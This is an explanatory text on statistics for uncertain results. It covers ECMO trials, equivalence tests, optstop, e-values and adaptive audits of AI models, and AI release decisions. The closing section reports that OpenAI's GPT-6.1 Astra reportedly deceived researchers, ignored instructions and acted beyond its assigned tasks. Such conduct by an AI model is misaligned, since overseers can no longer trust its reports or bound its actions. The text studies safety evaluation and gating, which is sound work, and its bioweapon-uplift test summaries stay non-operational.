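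The calculation is close to a weighted average on the logarithmic scale. If the prior has mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $s_0$, and the trial's estimate is $m$ with standard error $s$, the updated estimate is

$$\frac{m_0/s_0^2 + m/s^2}{1/s_0^2 + 1/s^2}$$

For EOLIA, $m$ is the logarithm of 0.76, or −0.27, and $s$ is about 0.16. The strong sceptic has $m_0 = 0$ and $s_0 = 0.15$. The updated estimate is about −0.13, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.88. The sceptic's prior and the trial's evidence have about equal weight, so the updated estimate is roughly halfway between $m_0$ and $m$.

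| Prior | Updated risk ratio (95% interval) | Chance of any benefit | Chance of at least 2 points fewer deaths | Chance of at least 20 points fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no prior opinion | 0.78 (0.56 to 1.04) | 96% | 92% | 2% |
| Strong sceptic | 0.88 (0.71 to 1.09) | 88% | 78% | 0% |
| Moderate enthusiast | 0.78 (0.63 to 0.96) | 99% | 97% | 0% |
| Based on earlier studies | 0.71 (0.55 to 0.94) | 99% | 98% | 4% |

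Under all four priors, ECMO probably reduces deaths, but almost certainly by less than the 20 percentage points the trial was designed to detect. The chance of any benefit would fall to 80% only for a sceptic whose prior carried as much weight as data from about 680 patients showing no difference between the groups. Whether the benefit is large enough to matter is a separate judgement. Goligher and colleagues suggest two points as a possible minimum, which they equate to about 500 lives a year in the United States, but ECMO is expensive and has its own risks.

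The 96% in the first row comes from the same data as the p-value of 0.09, so it is not additional evidence. With almost no prior opinion, the chance of benefit is roughly one minus half the two-sided p-value, which here is 1 − 0.045, or about 96%. Doctors find the chance of benefit easier to use than the p-value.

A later health technology assessment, *Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation*, objects that the reanalysis was unplanned, that its priors were very flexible, and that repeated analysis of the same data invites false positives, so it would treat the findings only as hypotheses. Goligher and colleagues accept that unplanned analyses call for caution, but point out that they kept the original outcome and question. Because they chose their priors after the results were public, a single favourable prior would have been weak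 evidence. The 88% from the strongly sceptical prior is harder to dismiss, because that prior works against the treatment, but EOLIA still did not succeed by its own plan.

The same exercise with Active Site's main outcome ends in disagreement. Suppose an enthusiast expects the forecasters' ratio of 2.25 and a sceptic expects 1.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale. The nine successes lower the enthusiast's estimate to about 1.7 and the sceptic's to 0.94. The enthusiast then thinks AI access is 94% likely to help, and the sceptic 42%. EOLIA's 101 deaths were enough to bring people with very different views to the same side of the question, but nine successes are too few to do that, so a Bayesian report on such a trial would mainly reflect the prior.

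A meta-analysis published after EOLIA, *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe acute respiratory distress syndrome in adult patients*, gives the same risk ratio, 0.76, with a narrower interval from 0.61 to 0.95. This supports the optimistic reading, but the meta-analysis includes an earlier trial, CESAR, that may be biased. CESAR's organisers moved patients in the ECMO group to a specialist hospital and did not standardise ventilation in the other group, so better general care may explain part of the benefit. Combining the trials reduces the effect of chance but would not remove this bias.

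### Tests for near-equality

The lack of statistical significance in the two trials does not show that either treatment makes no difference. To show that two groups have nearly equal outcomes, a team needs a different test and a pre-specified margin, the largest difference it would still accept.

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin $\Delta$, in one direction or the other. Analysts usually run two one-sided tests. If $d$ is the observed difference, both of these conditions must hold:

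$$\frac{d + \Delta}{\text{SE}} > 1.645 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\Delta - d}{\text{SE}} > 1.645$$

The first test rejects a difference of $-\Delta$ or worse, and the second rejects a difference of $+\Delta$ or more. Each test can use the full 5% alpha because both must succeed. Passing both is equivalent to having the 90% confidence interval lie entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

A non-inferiority test requires only one of the two conditions, that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than the margin. The new treatment may be better by any amount.

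Suppose the software company wants to replace its assistant with a cheaper one and will accept a catch rate up to five points lower. If engineers' true catch rate is 70% with either assistant, the company needs about 1,440 code changes per group for a 90% chance of showing non-inferiority, and about 1,820 for the same chance of showing equivalence. Halving the margin would roughly quadruple both numbers. The company needed only 470 per group to detect a ten-point improvement.

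Careless work also makes an equivalence test easier to pass. If engineers ignore the warnings, a bad assistant looks as good as the old one. In an ordinary comparison, the company has a reason to prevent this, because it makes a useful assistant look useless. The company could add a third group that works without any assistant. If neither assistant beats that group, their similar results are very weak evidence that the new one is as good as the old one.

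### Near-equality in *Safety Under Scaffolding*

AI experiments that don't need human participants can more easily reach the necessary sample sizes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether a model's safety scores change when it runs inside a scaffold, software that breaks up its tasks, gives it tools or has its answers checked. Six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, first directly and then through three scaffolds. The analysis covers 60,112 answers. Gringras had registered a margin of two percentage points in either direction, which is one more or one fewer unsafe answer in 50.

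The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly. ReAct, a scaffold that lets a model reason in steps and use simple tools, lowered this rate by 0.8 points (90% interval 0.30 to 1.19). A scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer also lowered it by 0.8 points (0.28 to 1.37). Both effects are statistically significant but lie inside the margin. Map-reduce, which splits a question into parts and then combines the answers, lowered the rate by 7.3 points, far outside the margin.

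Much of this precision came from giving every scaffold the same questions. By a rough calculation, using different questions for each scaffold would have required more than three times as many answers to estimate ReAct's effect as precisely.

The equivalence applies to the average across models and benchmarks. When Gringras compared each scaffold with direct questioning on each benchmark, only four of the 12 comparisons met the margin. The critic raised scores by 4.1 points on a test of truthfulness and by 2.1 on resistance to flattery, but its overall effect was slightly negative. It also raised one model's overall score by 3.8 points and lowered those of two others by 3.9. As in the pooled aducanumab forecast, opposite effects partly cancelled out. A company that uses one model for one purpose therefore can't rely on the average.

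Gringras departed from the registered plan in several ways, including using a different statistical model, adding a sixth AI model and replacing a benchmark that turned out not to measure safety. Gringras kept the same margin, which matters most here because anyone can show equivalence by widening the margin after seeing the interval. The significance of the two small effects is less secure, because it disappeared when Gringras left out the model that had helped to build the test software.

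Some of the large drop with the map-reduce scaffold may reflect a change in the test rather than less safe behaviour, because the scaffold often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing the parts on.

### Four kinds of result

A confidence interval can contain zero or exclude it, and it can lie inside the margin or reach beyond it. This gives four kinds of result:

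| | Interval inside the margin | Interval reaches beyond the margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Contains zero** | Near-equality | Unclear |
| **Excludes zero** | Real but negligible difference | Real difference, perhaps an important one |

For a ratio, "no difference" is 1 instead of zero. Analysts tend to use a 95% interval to check for a difference and a 90% interval to check the margin, so a result close to a boundary may need both.

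ReAct's overall effect was real but negligible. The map-reduce effect was large enough to be important, because its whole interval lies beyond two points. An interval that excludes zero can still be indeterminate. In the first code-review experiment, the assistant seemed to help, but perhaps not by the five points the company needed.

Active Site's and EOLIA's main results both belong in the "unclear" cell, but a one-sided margin would distinguish them. If EOLIA's designers had asked in advance whether early ECMO raised deaths by more than 10%, the upper limit of 1.04 would have ruled that out. The trial left the benefit uncertain but showed that serious harm to survival was unlikely. Active Site's interval does not rule out an effect in either direction.

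For Active Site, whether the models pass also depends on whether the margin is a difference or a ratio. Suppose a developer considers AI help acceptable if it raises the success rate by less than ten percentage points. The models would pass, because the upper limit was 6.9 points. If the margin is a doubling of the success rate, they would fail, because the upper limit for the ratio was 2.62. The ten-point margin might have seemed strict when the planners expected 18.8% of people to succeed without AI. With a success rate of 6.6%, even a doubling would fall within it. A team that is unsure how often people will succeed should therefore set its margin as a ratio, or set both kinds of margin and require the result to meet the stricter one.

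### Extend, repeat, act or wait

Extending an experiment is the quickest response, if the plan allowed for it. Active Site would have needed about 350 people per group for 90% power to detect a doubling from 6.6%, more than four times as many as it had. Few laboratories could expand a trial that much at short notice.

The researchers had a better opportunity to change the main outcome before they unblinded the data. They already knew there were few successes, which was why they replaced their planned significance test. They could have made progress through the tasks the main outcome at the same point, since they did not know which group was ahead, and nearly every participant would then have contributed information. The software company can plan for this by checking the total number of caught flaws halfway through, without separating the groups, and adding easier flaws if almost everyone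 fails, or harder ones if almost everyone succeeds.

A new study is the cleanest way to test a promising result, because its designers can choose the outcome and sample size with the first result in mind. Confirming EOLIA's 11-point difference with 90% power would take about 830 patients. Doctors who believe ECMO is 88% to 99% likely to save lives may consider it wrong to withhold it from half of those patients. Goligher and colleagues suggest using such probabilities to judge whether another trial would be ethical. Oversight experiments rarely have this ethical problem, but a repeat would often test a newer model, in which case it couldn't show whether the old result was luck.

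Sometimes a decision cannot wait. A precaution is worth taking if

$$p \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the harmful effect is real and large enough to matter, $L$ is the loss that the precaution would prevent and $C$ is its cost. If the chance that AI doubles a beginner's success is 13%, a safeguard that costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent is worth having, even though nobody has shown that the effect exists. AI companies face this choice when they decide whether to release a model.

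The cautious choice is not always obvious. Keeping filters on an AI model is cautious if the main worry is misuse. The cautious choice is harder to identify with ECMO, because withholding it protects patients from the machine's complications but may let more of them die. Anyone who acts on an unclear result should say that it was unclear. A company that keeps a safeguard because of Active Site's trial has made a judgement about risk, and should not later cite that decision as evidence that the models are dangerous.

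Reporting the result and waiting makes sense when little depends on an immediate answer and better evidence is on its way, but the wording matters. Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex laboratory procedures. That is fair if "substantially" means a rise of more than seven percentage points, but the trial did not rule out a doubling of the completion rate. A report should give the interval and the margin together, so that readers don't mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of safety.

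Waiting is also a bigger problem in AI research than in medicine. ECMO will still be useful to study in five years, but developers have already replaced the models that Active Site tested. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people often fail to distinguish how well users perform with AI today from how well they would perform after several years of practice. Even a precise result from summer 2025 would have shown only how well users performed at that time.

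The software company should decide how it will respond to an unclear result before the experiment starts. If the interval for serious misses contains both zero and the margin, it could plan to keep the assistant in the test environment and run one larger experiment with new flaws. A second unclear result would then end the project unless a named person approved more money.

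## Stopping rules in AI model evaluations: optstop and adaptive auditing

Active Site had to choose its number of participants before it knew how few of them would succeed. In an evaluation that involves only AI models, software can instead check the results after every few runs and determine whether to continue. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a free tool, optstop, that ends a test once the test has measured a model's performance precisely enough. Other researchers use e-values, which measure the evidence against a hypothesis and stay valid however often someone checks the data.

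### Stopping when the estimate is precise

AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some evaluations of leading models now use hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Most evaluations repeat every task the same number of times, so money goes to repeating tasks whose results are already clear.

The tool assumes that runs are nested within tasks, and tasks within a group, such as one model on one benchmark. For each task and each group, it calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability, given the prior and the statistical model. The group calculation allows tasks to differ in difficulty and pulls the estimate for a task with few runs towards the group's average.

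Sampling stops when either of two rules is met. The precision rule requires a narrow interval, by default a 97% interval less than five percentage points wide. The stabilisation rule requires the interval's width to have stopped changing, which the software checks by fitting a straight line to the most recent widths and seeing whether it is almost flat. Otherwise, the evaluation runs to its planned end.

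Precision can be misleading when success is rare. A model with a success rate of 1 in 200 will fail all of its first 50 attempts about 78% of the time, and the interval will then be narrow and close to zero. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a five-point target in effect becomes a one-point target.

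This safeguard works only at the low end of the scale. If the software company's assistant catches 99.5% of planted flaws, optstop applies no extra caution, even though the company worries about the rare misses. The company should score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0, so that it measures the 0.5% miss rate instead.

### Nine tests of optstop

*Knowing When to Stop*, by AISI's Toby Pilditch, reports the tests behind the tool's headline result, a 57% to 97% reduction in planned runs. Pilditch used nine evaluations, one for each combination of three kinds of score (pass or fail, ratings from 0 to 10, and continuous scores) and three levels of performance. Each had about 200 tasks, with ten runs per task. All ran to the end in "shadow mode", in which the software only records where it would have stopped. The score at that point differed from the full evaluation's score by 0.6 percentage points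 on average and 2.2 at most.

The savings were largest for continuous scores, at 93% to 97%, because each of these scores gives more information than a pass or a fail. Ten runs per task is also a lot, and a design with fewer would leave less to save. In one case the software would have stopped after 54 runs, each on a different one of the 200 tasks. That is enough to estimate an average, but a team looking for a dangerous failure may want to run the other 146.

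Neither the safeguard nor the stabilisation rule affected these nine tests. The lowest success rate was about 5%, well above the safeguard's limit, and no interval would have met the default criterion for stabilisation.

Pilditch tested both features separately on simulated data. When the true success rate was 0.65%, a version without the safeguard stopped after 120 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. But this simulation applied the safeguard to any rate below 10%, while the default limit is 1%. The 2.7% estimate is above that default, so the default settings might not have prevented the early stop. The simulation of the stabilisation rule used a limit 100 times looser than the default.

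In another simulation, intervals that should have contained the true success rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this partly to the limited amount of data. A more specific reason may be that the interval describes the average over the tasks in the test, while the true rate in the simulation was the average over all tasks of that kind. A simple calculation shows that ignoring the chance variation in which tasks were in the test would by itself reduce coverage from 94% to about 82%.

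The difference can be large. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, optstop would have stopped after 815 of 1,980 runs, with an interval less than five points wide. By a rough calculation, an interval for new questions of the same kind would have been about 13 points wide, and finishing all the runs would have narrowed it only to 12. Stopping early was right, because more repeats would have wasted money. But a company that wants to know how its assistant will handle next month's code needs more tasks, and an interval that allows for the differences between them.

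### Precision and rejection

A precise estimate can still leave it unclear whether to open the next stage. Suppose the company will open stage two only if engineers with the assistant catch more than 65% of flaws. The precision rule might stop the test with an interval from 63% to 67.8%. The company then knows the catch rate quite well, but the result is indeterminate because the interval includes 65%. A rule designed for the gate would have continued the test in this case, and would have stopped it much sooner if the catch rate had been 90%.

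The two kinds of rule also bias the estimate differently. A test that stops when it rejects a hypothesis exaggerates the effect on average, as clinical trials that stop early do. Stopping for precision causes little exaggeration, because the width of an interval depends mainly on the amount of data and much less on whether the results are favorable. The exception is near 0% or 100%, where a streak of identical results also narrows the interval.

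For the same reason, a company can run a test until the estimate is precise and then check its gate once, with little effect on the false-positive rate. It should use a separate significance test for that check. If it relied on optstop's interval instead, and the simulation's errors fell equally on both sides, an assistant whose true catch rate was exactly at the threshold would pass about 10% of the time instead of 3%.

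### Betting against the null hypothesis

E-values are easiest to understand as the winnings from a bet. Suppose that in each run, the company shows its assistant two code changes and asks which one contains a planted flaw. The null hypothesis is that the assistant is guessing and so has a 50% chance of passing each run.

A sceptic who believes the null hypothesis should be willing to bet at even odds. The company starts with $1 and stakes 60% of its money on a pass each time. A pass multiplies its money by 1.6, and a failure by 0.4. If the assistant is guessing, the bet is fair, because the average of 1.6 and 0.4 is 1.

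| Run | Result | Money after the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | $1.60 |
| 2 | Pass | $2.56 |
| 3 | Pass | $4.10 |
| 4 | Fail | $1.64 |
| 5 | Pass | $2.62 |
| 6 | Pass | $4.19 |
| 7 | Pass | $6.71 |
| 8 | Pass | $10.74 |
| 9 | Pass | $17.18 |
| 10 | Pass | $27.49 |

The money is the e-value. At an alpha of 5%, the company can reject the null hypothesis as soon as it reaches 1/0.05 = 20, which happens here on the tenth run. The general rule is Ville's inequality. If $E_t$ is the money after run $t$ and the null hypothesis is true, then

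$$P\left(E_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for at least one } t\right) \le \alpha$$

In a fair game, the company has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning its $1 into $20. If it stopped as soon as it had $20 and got there more often than that, it would finish with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This is true however often the company looks and whenever it planned to finish, so it needs no alpha-spending function or fixed sample size.

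The size of the stake is a guess about the assistant. Staking 60% is the best choice if the true pass rate is 80%, because the multipliers 1.6 and 0.4 are then the ratios of the probabilities under the two hypotheses, 0.8/0.5 and 0.2/0.5. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, show that the average number of runs needed for such a ratio to reach the threshold is roughly

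$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the average growth in the logarithm of the money per run. At a true pass rate of 80%, $\mu$ is 0.193 and the company needs about 16 runs. At 70%, it needs about 55. At 65%, $\mu$ is negative, so the company will probably lose its money even though the assistant is better than guessing. A stake of 30% would have reached the threshold in about 66 runs. The company may also change the stake as it learns, provided that it chooses each stake before it sees the next result.

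The company can't start again with a new dollar after losing most of the first one, because each restart adds another chance of a false positive. But it may carry its winnings forward. Patra and Jha (2026) point out in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* that e-values from independent studies can be multiplied. If one experiment ends inconclusively with an e-value of 6 and a new one on the same hypothesis reaches 4, the product is 24, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis. This is allowed even if the company ran the new experiment only because the old one looked promising.

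### What the freedom to look costs

This freedom reduces statistical power. Patra and Jha simulated a trial of a reading app with up to 1,000 pupils per group, in which researchers checked the results after every ten pupils per group. When the app had no effect, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produced a false positive in 37.6% of trials. Stopping when an e-value reached 20 did so in 2.2%. This second rate was below 5% partly because Ville's inequality limits false positives even in trials that never end, and these trials ended at 1,000 pupils per group.

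They then gave the app a small real effect, 0.2 standard deviations.

| Pupils per group | E-value has detected the effect | One test planned for that size |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21% | 52% |
| 400 | 48% | about 81% |

By 1,000 pupils per group, the e-value had detected the effect in 92% of trials. For the same power, a single test needs about 570 per group, and an O'Brien-Fleming design with five looks needs at most about 580. Early stopping offsets part of the difference, because half of the trials in which the e-value detected the effect had finished by 390 pupils per group. But group sequential designs like O'Brien-Fleming often stop early too. Patra and Jha describe group sequential designs as a middle ground, suitable when the team can plan its looks.

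The same mathematics can provide a guarantee when a team stops an evaluation because its estimate is precise enough. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so the team may stop at any of them. To construct it, the analyst bets against every possible success rate at once and keeps the rates for which the bet has not grown to 20 times the starting stake.

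In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) use this method to estimate a model's average score on a fixed set of questions. They use older models' answers to predict which questions will be most informative, ask those more often, and correct for the uneven sampling. The guarantee holds even if the predictions are bad. On some datasets, however, choosing questions at random worked better than the more sophisticated rules.

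### Repeated runs can make the bet unfair

Correlated runs are still a problem with Ville's inequality, which requires the bet to be fair at every step, given all the results so far. Repeated attempts at one task can violate this condition.

Suppose the assistant always passes half of the tasks and always fails the other half, so its average pass rate is 50%. If the first task is one it always passes, and the company runs that task seven times in a row, the money grows to $1.6^7 \approx 27$. The company would therefore reject a true hypothesis about the average at least half the time, not 5%.

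One solution is to choose tasks at random and place one bet per task, paid out according to the share of attempts that pass. If the stake is 60% of the current money, a task with seven passes in ten attempts multiplies the money by 1.24, because seven wins and three losses give a net gain of 40% of the stake. A group sequential design handles the same problem through the information fraction.

### An audit that searches for failures

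Testers often choose their next question based on the model's last answer. If a model gets a chemistry question wrong, they ask more about chemistry. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but an ordinary statistical test isn't valid here because the sample no longer represents typical use. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, May 2026) shows what testers can conclude from such a search.

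Adaptive auditing defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a certain share of use, 5% in the experiments, and on which the model's accuracy is below a required level. The audit tests two hypotheses at the same time. The "model's null" is that no failure mode exists. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor will have found one by a certain test case, say the 40th, and will keep testing failing groups from then on. The model fails the audit if the model's null is rejected and passes if the auditor's null is rejected.

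For each test, the auditor picks a group that looks weak, draws a random case from it and bets on the result. Suppose the required accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets that the true figure is 70%. A wrong answer doubles the money (0.30/0.15) and a right answer cuts it by 18% (0.70/0.85). Five wrong answers in a row would take it past 20 times the starting stake. The draw must be random because an auditor who picks individual questions that the model is known to get wrong can win the bet even if every large group meets the standard.

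The bet on a pass begins only at the 40th case. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can do better before then, because an audit that is about to find a failure cannot be distinguished from one that never will. If the auditor then bets on an accuracy of 95%, the model needs 27 right answers in a row to pass, so the earliest possible pass is at the 66th case. The two bets don't have to split alpha, because the two hypotheses cannot both be true.

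In their first experiment, the researchers used the 448 GPQA questions to simulate a model that was weak in chemistry. The auditor, a set of small neural networks, learned after each answer where the model was likely to fail. It found the weakness much more often than audits that followed a plan fixed in advance. The best version of the bet adjusted its size to the results and allowed for the time the auditor needed to find a weak group. An auditor given the weakness from the start needed only about 15 to 25 questions to detect it. When the simulated model had no weakness, none of the methods reported one.

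The second experiment used a real AI system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Overall, it agreed with human experts 88% of the time, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Eleven categories fell below the required 83%. The auditor concentrated on the weak categories without prior information about which they were. The adaptive bet again had the most statistical power.

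A pass is much harder to interpret than a failure. In the first experiment, the weaker audits often passed models that did have a failure mode. These verdicts were formally correct because the auditors had not found one, but a reader could easily take them as proof that the model was safe. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass would prove this only if the auditor were certain to find any failure mode eventually, and only as the number of cases before the bet on a pass grows indefinitely. As with equivalence tests, careless work makes it easier to pass. A pass also doesn't rule out a failure that affects one input in 1,000, because that rate is below the audit's 5% limit.

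*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses Ville's inequality to bound the chance of a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. Whenever testing reveals a new kind, it moves to the list of known failures, and the bound then covers the kinds still unseen. Testers can check the bound as often as they like.

### Choosing a method for each gate

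| | Group sequential design | E-values | optstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the team may look | At planned looks, or extra ones with a spending function | At any time | After any batch |
| Reason for stopping | Benefit, harm or futility | Enough evidence against a hypothesis | The estimate is precise or has stopped changing |
| False-positive rate | Close to alpha | At most alpha, often well below it | Not controlled |
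| Repeated runs of a task | Adjust the information fraction | One bet per task | Interval covers only the tasks tested |
| Choosing cases by earlier answers | Not suitable | Possible, if the bet stays fair for every choice | Not suitable; needs random order |

A group sequential design is usually best for a pass gate that depends on people, such as the company's comparison of engineers with and without the assistant. Engineers' time is expensive, the results arrive on a schedule, and the company knows roughly how many changes it can afford. A design that let the company look at the results every hour would add little and would need more data for the same power.

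A harm gate on shipped code is a better use for e-values, because flaws surface at irregular times and the monitoring has no natural end. Suppose the company accepts serious flaws in at most 1% of changes and bets on a rate of 3%. Each flaw triples its money, and each clean change costs it 2%. Five flaws in the first 100 changes would bring the money to about $35 and trigger the gate. Four would bring it to only $11, which would not trigger the gate, although four would have been enough in a single test planned for 100 changes. Since a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, the company could set alpha for this gate at 10%. This lowers the threshold to $10, so four flaws would be enough.

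Adaptive auditing works best between stages, when the company wants to find weaknesses before customers do. The company should stop the work if the model fails the audit, and should treat a pass only as permission to go on to its ordinary gate.

optstop is useful for measuring many models or prompts cheaply, for example in a pilot that helps the company choose a sample size. AISI suggests trying it first on a completed evaluation, then in shadow mode, and only then letting it stop live runs. The company should take the shadow stage seriously if it cares about rare events, since the nine published tests did not cover them.

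## Release decisions at AI companies: when doubt counts as a fired gate

An audit that finds no weakness may have missed one, so an AI company must decide how to treat that doubt before it releases a model. In May 2025, Anthropic could not tell whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help novices make biological weapons, and it released the model with stronger protections than any earlier model had. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests of its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

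### The evidence on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 (ASL-3) adds security controls against theft of the model and filters that block help with biological weapons. A model requires ASL-3 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them.

In the model's system card, a report published at release, Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test. A rule-out test is meant to show that a model is below a threshold, and a rule-in test is meant to show that it has crossed one. Most of the tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are harder to run and usually need human participants.

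| Test | Limit | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People planning how to acquire a bioweapon, with and without AI | Score ratio up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more dangerous | 2.53 |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out the capability, above 80% suggests it | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above, as was an older model |
| 33 questions on bioweapons | At least 27 answered as well as experts | 17 |
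| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Experts from the consulting firm Deloitte also questioned the model and found substantially more risk at some steps towards a weapon. But the model still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

The plan calls for further evaluation when scores on the virology tasks fall between 50% and 80%, a useful middle zone that many gates lack. Anthropic scored these tasks on up to five attempts. That would give a useless system five chances to pass a test of benefit, but it is reasonable in a test for danger because an attacker can also try again. On a different set of biology questions, Anthropic used the average score (0.45) instead of the best of 30 attempts (0.81), because an attacker could not tell which answers were right.

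The planning trial was small, with groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to write a plan. Deloitte graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, compared with 25% ± 13% for people with only the internet. The ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

A rough calculation supports that judgement. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, the interval is much wider. Both intervals include 2.8, so the result is indeterminate. If the true ratio were 2.53, a study would need about 260 people per group to have a 90% chance of showing that it was below 2.8.

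The trial could not have shown danger by its own standard, either. With the control group at 25%, even a perfect score in the group using AI would have given a ratio of 4, below the danger level of 5. As in Active Site's trial, the planners had set a limit whose meaning depended on how well people did without AI.

Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released at the same time, had a ratio of 1.70, and Anthropic concluded that it did not need ASL-3. The interval around that ratio stays below 2.8 if the ± figures are standard deviations, but not if they are standard errors. The trial had also used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model, so the decision rested partly on Sonnet 4's lower results in other tests.

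### A decision made before the tests were finished

Anthropic decided to strengthen the protections for its next top model before it knew these results. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to need only the old protections, but had improved on some of the biology tests. The company therefore acted early so that it would be prepared and could start fixing problems with the new measures. It also warned that tests take longer to give a clear answer as models approach a threshold.

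The system card lists ASL-3 as "required" for Claude Opus 4, while Anthropic's report on the protections calls them precautionary and leaves open whether the model needs them. The difference arises largely because an indeterminate result fires the gate under Anthropic's policy. In announcing the decision, Anthropic said that a model needs the higher level if it reaches a threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that it is sufficiently far below one.

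Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether such tests measure the real risk. Anthropic itself says written plans are a much weaker test than real conditions, where an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill. This is good reason to doubt the size of the danger but less reason to ignore the result, because the response was fairly limited. Anthropic still sold the model, and it expected the filters to block a narrow range of requests, including some legitimate ones, and to use a moderate amount of extra computing.

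### Which hypothesis gets the benefit of the doubt

A drug company has to show that its drug works. The null hypothesis is that the drug does nothing, so a small or careless trial usually leaves the company without an approval. But if the null hypothesis in a test for danger is that the system is safe, a small or careless test usually finds nothing, and the system goes on to the next stage.

The remedy is to make danger the null hypothesis, as a non-inferiority test does when it assumes that the new treatment is unacceptably worse. Suppose that a model makes $n$ attempts at a dangerous task, succeeds $x$ times, and counts as dangerous if its true success rate is at least $L$. If $X$ is the number of successes expected from chance at a rate of exactly $L$, the two rules are

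$$\text{assume safe: stop only if } P(X \ge x) \le \alpha$$

$$\text{assume unsafe: go on only if } P(X \le x) \le \alpha$$

In one of Anthropic's software tests, models had to write a program that finds near-duplicate lines in a file. If a model succeeded in at least 20% of attempts, Anthropic could not rule out that it could do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching that level prompts closer study rather than new protections. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 8 of 29 attempts, or 28%.

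With 29 attempts and an alpha of 5%, a team that assumes the model is safe stops only at ten or more successes, while a team that assumes it is dangerous continues only at zero or one. Results from two to nine are indeterminate, so Sonnet 4, with eight successes, would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. Anthropic compared the observed rate with 20%, which amounts to stopping at six successes. The table gives the chance that each rule stops a model.

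| True success rate | Assume safe (stop at 10) | Compare the rates (stop at 6) | Assume unsafe (stop at 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under 0.1% | 6% | 80% |
| 20% | 5% | 54% | 99% |
| 30% | 36% | 91% | Almost 100% |

If a company assumes that models are safe, it lets through almost two-thirds of those with a success rate of 30%, well above the limit. It would catch nearly all of them by assuming danger instead, but it would also stop four-fifths of models whose success rate is only half the limit.

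More data reduces these needless stops. With 100 attempts, a team that assumes danger can proceed after up to 13 successes, and a model with a true rate of 10% passes 88% of the time. The choice of null hypothesis determines who has a reason to improve the test. A developer that must rule out danger needs at least 14 attempts to have any chance of passing. If the model is assumed safe, a developer can run five attempts, and a model with a true rate of 30% has only a 3% chance of being stopped.

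Neither default helps if testers get less out of a model than an attacker would. A developer that keeps submitting new versions also gets another chance to pass with each one. If five versions are all exactly at the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. A company that tests several candidates should say how many it tested.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a missed bar without a number

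OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

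*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and people expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Exceeding instructions is more worrying in a model used that way, since fewer people would be watching.

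The threshold, the number of test runs and the size of the shortfall do not appear to be public. "Didn't quite" suggests a narrow miss, but the reports of deception sound more serious. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the model missed a limit that OpenAI had set beforehand or whether managers judged the evidence as a whole. This affects what others can learn from the case, because only a preset limit has a false-alarm rate that can be calculated.

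The decision still counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company gave up a planned product when it could have explained the result away. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Without the test results for both versions, outsiders cannot judge how much of the improvement was real and how much came from having a second try.

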